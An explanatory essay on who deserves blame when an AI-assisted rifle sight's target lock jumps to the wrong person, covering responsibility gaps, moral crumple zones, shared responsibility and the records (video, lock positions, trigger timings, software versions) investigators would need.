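Someone may deserve blame even if no court can punish anyone. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn can create a "responsibility gap" because their makers and users can no longer predict or control them. Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in 2007, arguing that if an autonomous weapon kills the wrong person, it may be unfair to blame the programmer or the commander, and pointless to blame the machine.

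*The Start Button Problem* (2025) replies that the commander still had control because he or she could choose whether to switch the weapon on. The soldier who locked onto the target and squeezed the trigger had even more control. But control over starting something isn't enough for blame. Devitt's *Meaningful Human Command* also requires knowledge, the capability to decide and reasonable foresight of the consequences. The soldier in the second version is responsible for taking a shot in a market street, but doesn't necessarily deserve the same blame as someone who chose to shoot the shopkeeper.

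The responsibility gap is narrower for rifle sights than the one Sparrow describes for autonomous weapons. Nobody could have predicted that the lock would jump to this particular shopkeeper, but the maker could have measured how often it jumps to the wrong target, and whoever accepted that rate can be held responsible for accepting it. The gap would widen if the sight kept learning in the field, because the measured rate would then go out of date.

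The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish four responsibility gaps, which *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) summarises. In a culpability gap, nobody can be blamed for a harm. In a moral or public accountability gap, nobody can explain why it happened. In an active responsibility gap, nobody is in a position to prevent it. An army could close the last three for jumping locks by keeping records and making a named officer responsible for monitoring how often locks jump. There might still be nobody to blame for the shopkeeper's death, but similar deaths would be less likely.

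Heller doubts that this problem is new. Soldiers already misidentify people and reliable missiles already malfunction without anyone committing a crime, so he thinks a responsibility gap matters only if it is larger than the one armies have now. Bo answers that the existing gap isn't inevitable, and that it is hard to compare human errors with machine errors when each causes the other. Some human errors are "forced errors", mistakes that the rest of the system made inevitable. If the soldier in the second version followed the crosshairs onto the shopkeeper because training had taught them to follow the crosshairs, calling this human error would leave out most of the explanation.

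Heller's comparison is still useful because an army could measure how often soldiers hit the wrong person with and without the sight. But Bo is right that the totals wouldn't show who was responsible for any one death.

### Blaming the nearest person

In practice, the soldier may get too much blame, rather than everyone getting too little. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people can wrongly hold someone responsible for an action when that person had little control over the machine involved. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, explains that a moral crumple zone instead protects the technology, at the expense of the nearest operator.

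Bo cites Elish's finding that airline pilots kept most of the responsibility for flights even as automation took over more of the flying. Something similar happened after an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The software had detected her more than five seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, and the safety driver was looking away from the road. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, and the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver had failed to do the job of watching the road, so this wasn't a pure crumple zone, but the criminal blame still fell on one of several people who could have prevented the death.

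Smart Shooter's assurances fit this pattern closely. Its chief executive, Michal Mor, discussed the sights in a July 2026 interview with the Israeli business paper Calcalist. According to the summary in Smart Shooter's *In the Press*, the decision on whom to shoot will always stay with the soldier rather than the machine. That is meant to reassure people about control, but if a sight's lock jumped to the wrong person, a lawyer could quote the same words to argue that the soldier was responsible.

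There is a case for blaming the soldier, who chose the target, decided to fire in a market street and could usually have let go of the trigger. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) accepts that the nearest operator often has a duty to be the last barrier before harm, but suggests asking whether that role demands too much of them or conflicts with their other duties. During the release delay, a soldier has to keep the crosshairs on a moving gunman and also watch for people walking in from the side. If tests show that most trained soldiers can't do both, it is unfair to blame an individual soldier for failing.

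Unfair blame also harms the person blamed. Devitt's *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) warns of moral injury to operators who feel guilty for an accident they couldn't have caused without the technology around them.

### Sharing an action without diluting it

*Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021) describes a third position, in which some scholars treat people and AI as one extended agency and hold all its parts jointly responsible. Holding the sight responsible seems to achieve little, since it can't pay compensation or regret anything. Joint responsibility works better for the people and institutions behind the sight. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* calls this distributed responsibility, in which several people share responsibility throughout a system's life and others can trace who is responsible for what.

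People who act together can each be fully responsible for the result. If two people push a car off a cliff with someone inside, each is a murderer. Similarly, a blending weight (α) of 0.75 means the machine contributed 75% of the motion, not that the shooter bears 25% of the responsibility. A soldier who deliberately locks onto a civilian is fully responsible at any value of α, while one whose weapon's motors swing the barrel onto someone else may bear very little responsibility, even when α is low.

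A motorised prosthetic hand shows why a user's experience with a device matters more to blame than the device's share of the motion. Suppose the hand tightens its grip when it senses something slipping, and hurts a child in a handshake. A wearer who had noticed the problem for months and offered the hand anyway would be much more to blame than one whose hand started doing this after a software update that morning, even though the motors squeezed the same amount in both cases. The soldier in the fourth version is like the second wearer, provided nobody had mentioned the update.

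The maker's claims to users also matter. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues imagine a car that can complete whole trips by itself. Its maker emphasises this in advertising but requires the driver to supervise constantly, though without holding the wheel. A driver who relaxes is at fault, but so is a company that encouraged it. Smart Shooter promises in its brochure that fatigue and stress will no longer affect shots. If soldiers trust the lock too much as a result, the company has contributed to that.

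When people share responsibility, each may treat the others' shares as an excuse. Bo quotes Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan's description of air strikes after which targeting staff blame the commander, the commander blames the intelligence, and "everyone can persuade themselves" that they are not at fault. The best protection is probably to assign responsibility for each task before anyone fires. If a named engineer is responsible for the wrong-lock rate and a named officer for where soldiers use the gate, neither can easily blame the soldier afterwards.

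### What the sight would have to record

None of this helps investigators who can't tell which of the four versions happened. The soldier may honestly remember locking onto a gunman in all of them. These records would separate them:

| Record | What it could show |
|---|---|
| Video without the sight's markings | Who was in view, and what the shopkeeper was carrying |
| Position of the lock in every frame | Whether the lock moved to another person |
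| Times of the trigger pull, any letting go and the shot | How long the delay was, and whether the soldier tried to stop |
| Direction of the barrel | Whether the soldier was following the crosshairs or had turned away |
| Software version and settings | Whether an update or a changed setting made the difference |

The times of these events matter most. Suppose the soldier pulled the trigger at 0 seconds, the lock jumped at 1.90 and the rifle fired at 2.05. The soldier had 0.15 seconds to react, which is too short for anyone. If the lock had jumped at 0.60, the soldier would have had 1.45 seconds, and investigators would want to know why they kept squeezing the trigger. The clocks have to agree closely, because if the camera's clock was 0.1 seconds out, the soldier might have had 0.25 seconds to react, and the answer would be much less clear.

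A list of locks without video could be badly misleading. Trackers usually give each object a number and keep using it for whatever they identify as the same object. If the software mistakes the shopkeeper for the gunman, the number doesn't change, and the list shows one unbroken lock.

For the fourth version, investigators could run the video and sensor data through both the old software and the new. If the old software drops the lock behind the van and the new software moves it to the shopkeeper, the update changed the outcome. This works only if someone kept the old software and the unmarked video. The settings matter too, since Smart Shooter advertises "greater user control over parameters" in its latest model, and a soldier or armourer might have changed something.

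Even perfect records wouldn't show what the soldier noticed. Investigators who watch two seconds of video 20 times can easily come to think the danger was obvious.

At least one gated rifle has recorded much of this. According to Talon Precision Optics' *About TrackingPoint*, the TrackingPoint scope recorded video of each shot from the moment the shooter tagged the target until 15 seconds after firing, and saved still pictures and data about the shot. Popular Science's *The 'Intelligent' Rifle, Now With iPad App, Wi-Fi, Infallible Accuracy* compared it to the data recorders on airliners, and the gun magazine Recoil suggested police might want the video as evidence. The company mostly offered the recordings to hunters as a way to share their shots. Neither the company's page nor the magazines mention recording the software version or when the shooter released the trigger.

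There is less public evidence about SMASH. Mor has watched video from sights that soldiers used on 7 October 2023, so at least some of them could record. Soldier Systems' *SIG Range Day 20* reports that soldiers can share the sight picture over command networks, where someone could presumably save it. But the 2026 brochure lists no recording function, and Smart Shooter doesn't seem to have published whether the sight logs locks, trigger pulls or releases. No sight now in military service is publicly known to record everything in the table.

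No public report seems to describe a shot fired with a smart sight hitting the wrong person. Bo wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet faced prosecution for a war crime involving an autonomous weapon or AI-enabled targeting. The lack of reports and prosecutions is poor evidence that such mistakes don't happen. Thousands of SMASH sights were in use in the Gaza war by the end of 2023, and a bullet wound doesn't show which sight was on the rifle. Unless the army keeps the data and releases it, a victim's family may never learn that a computer helped to time the shot.
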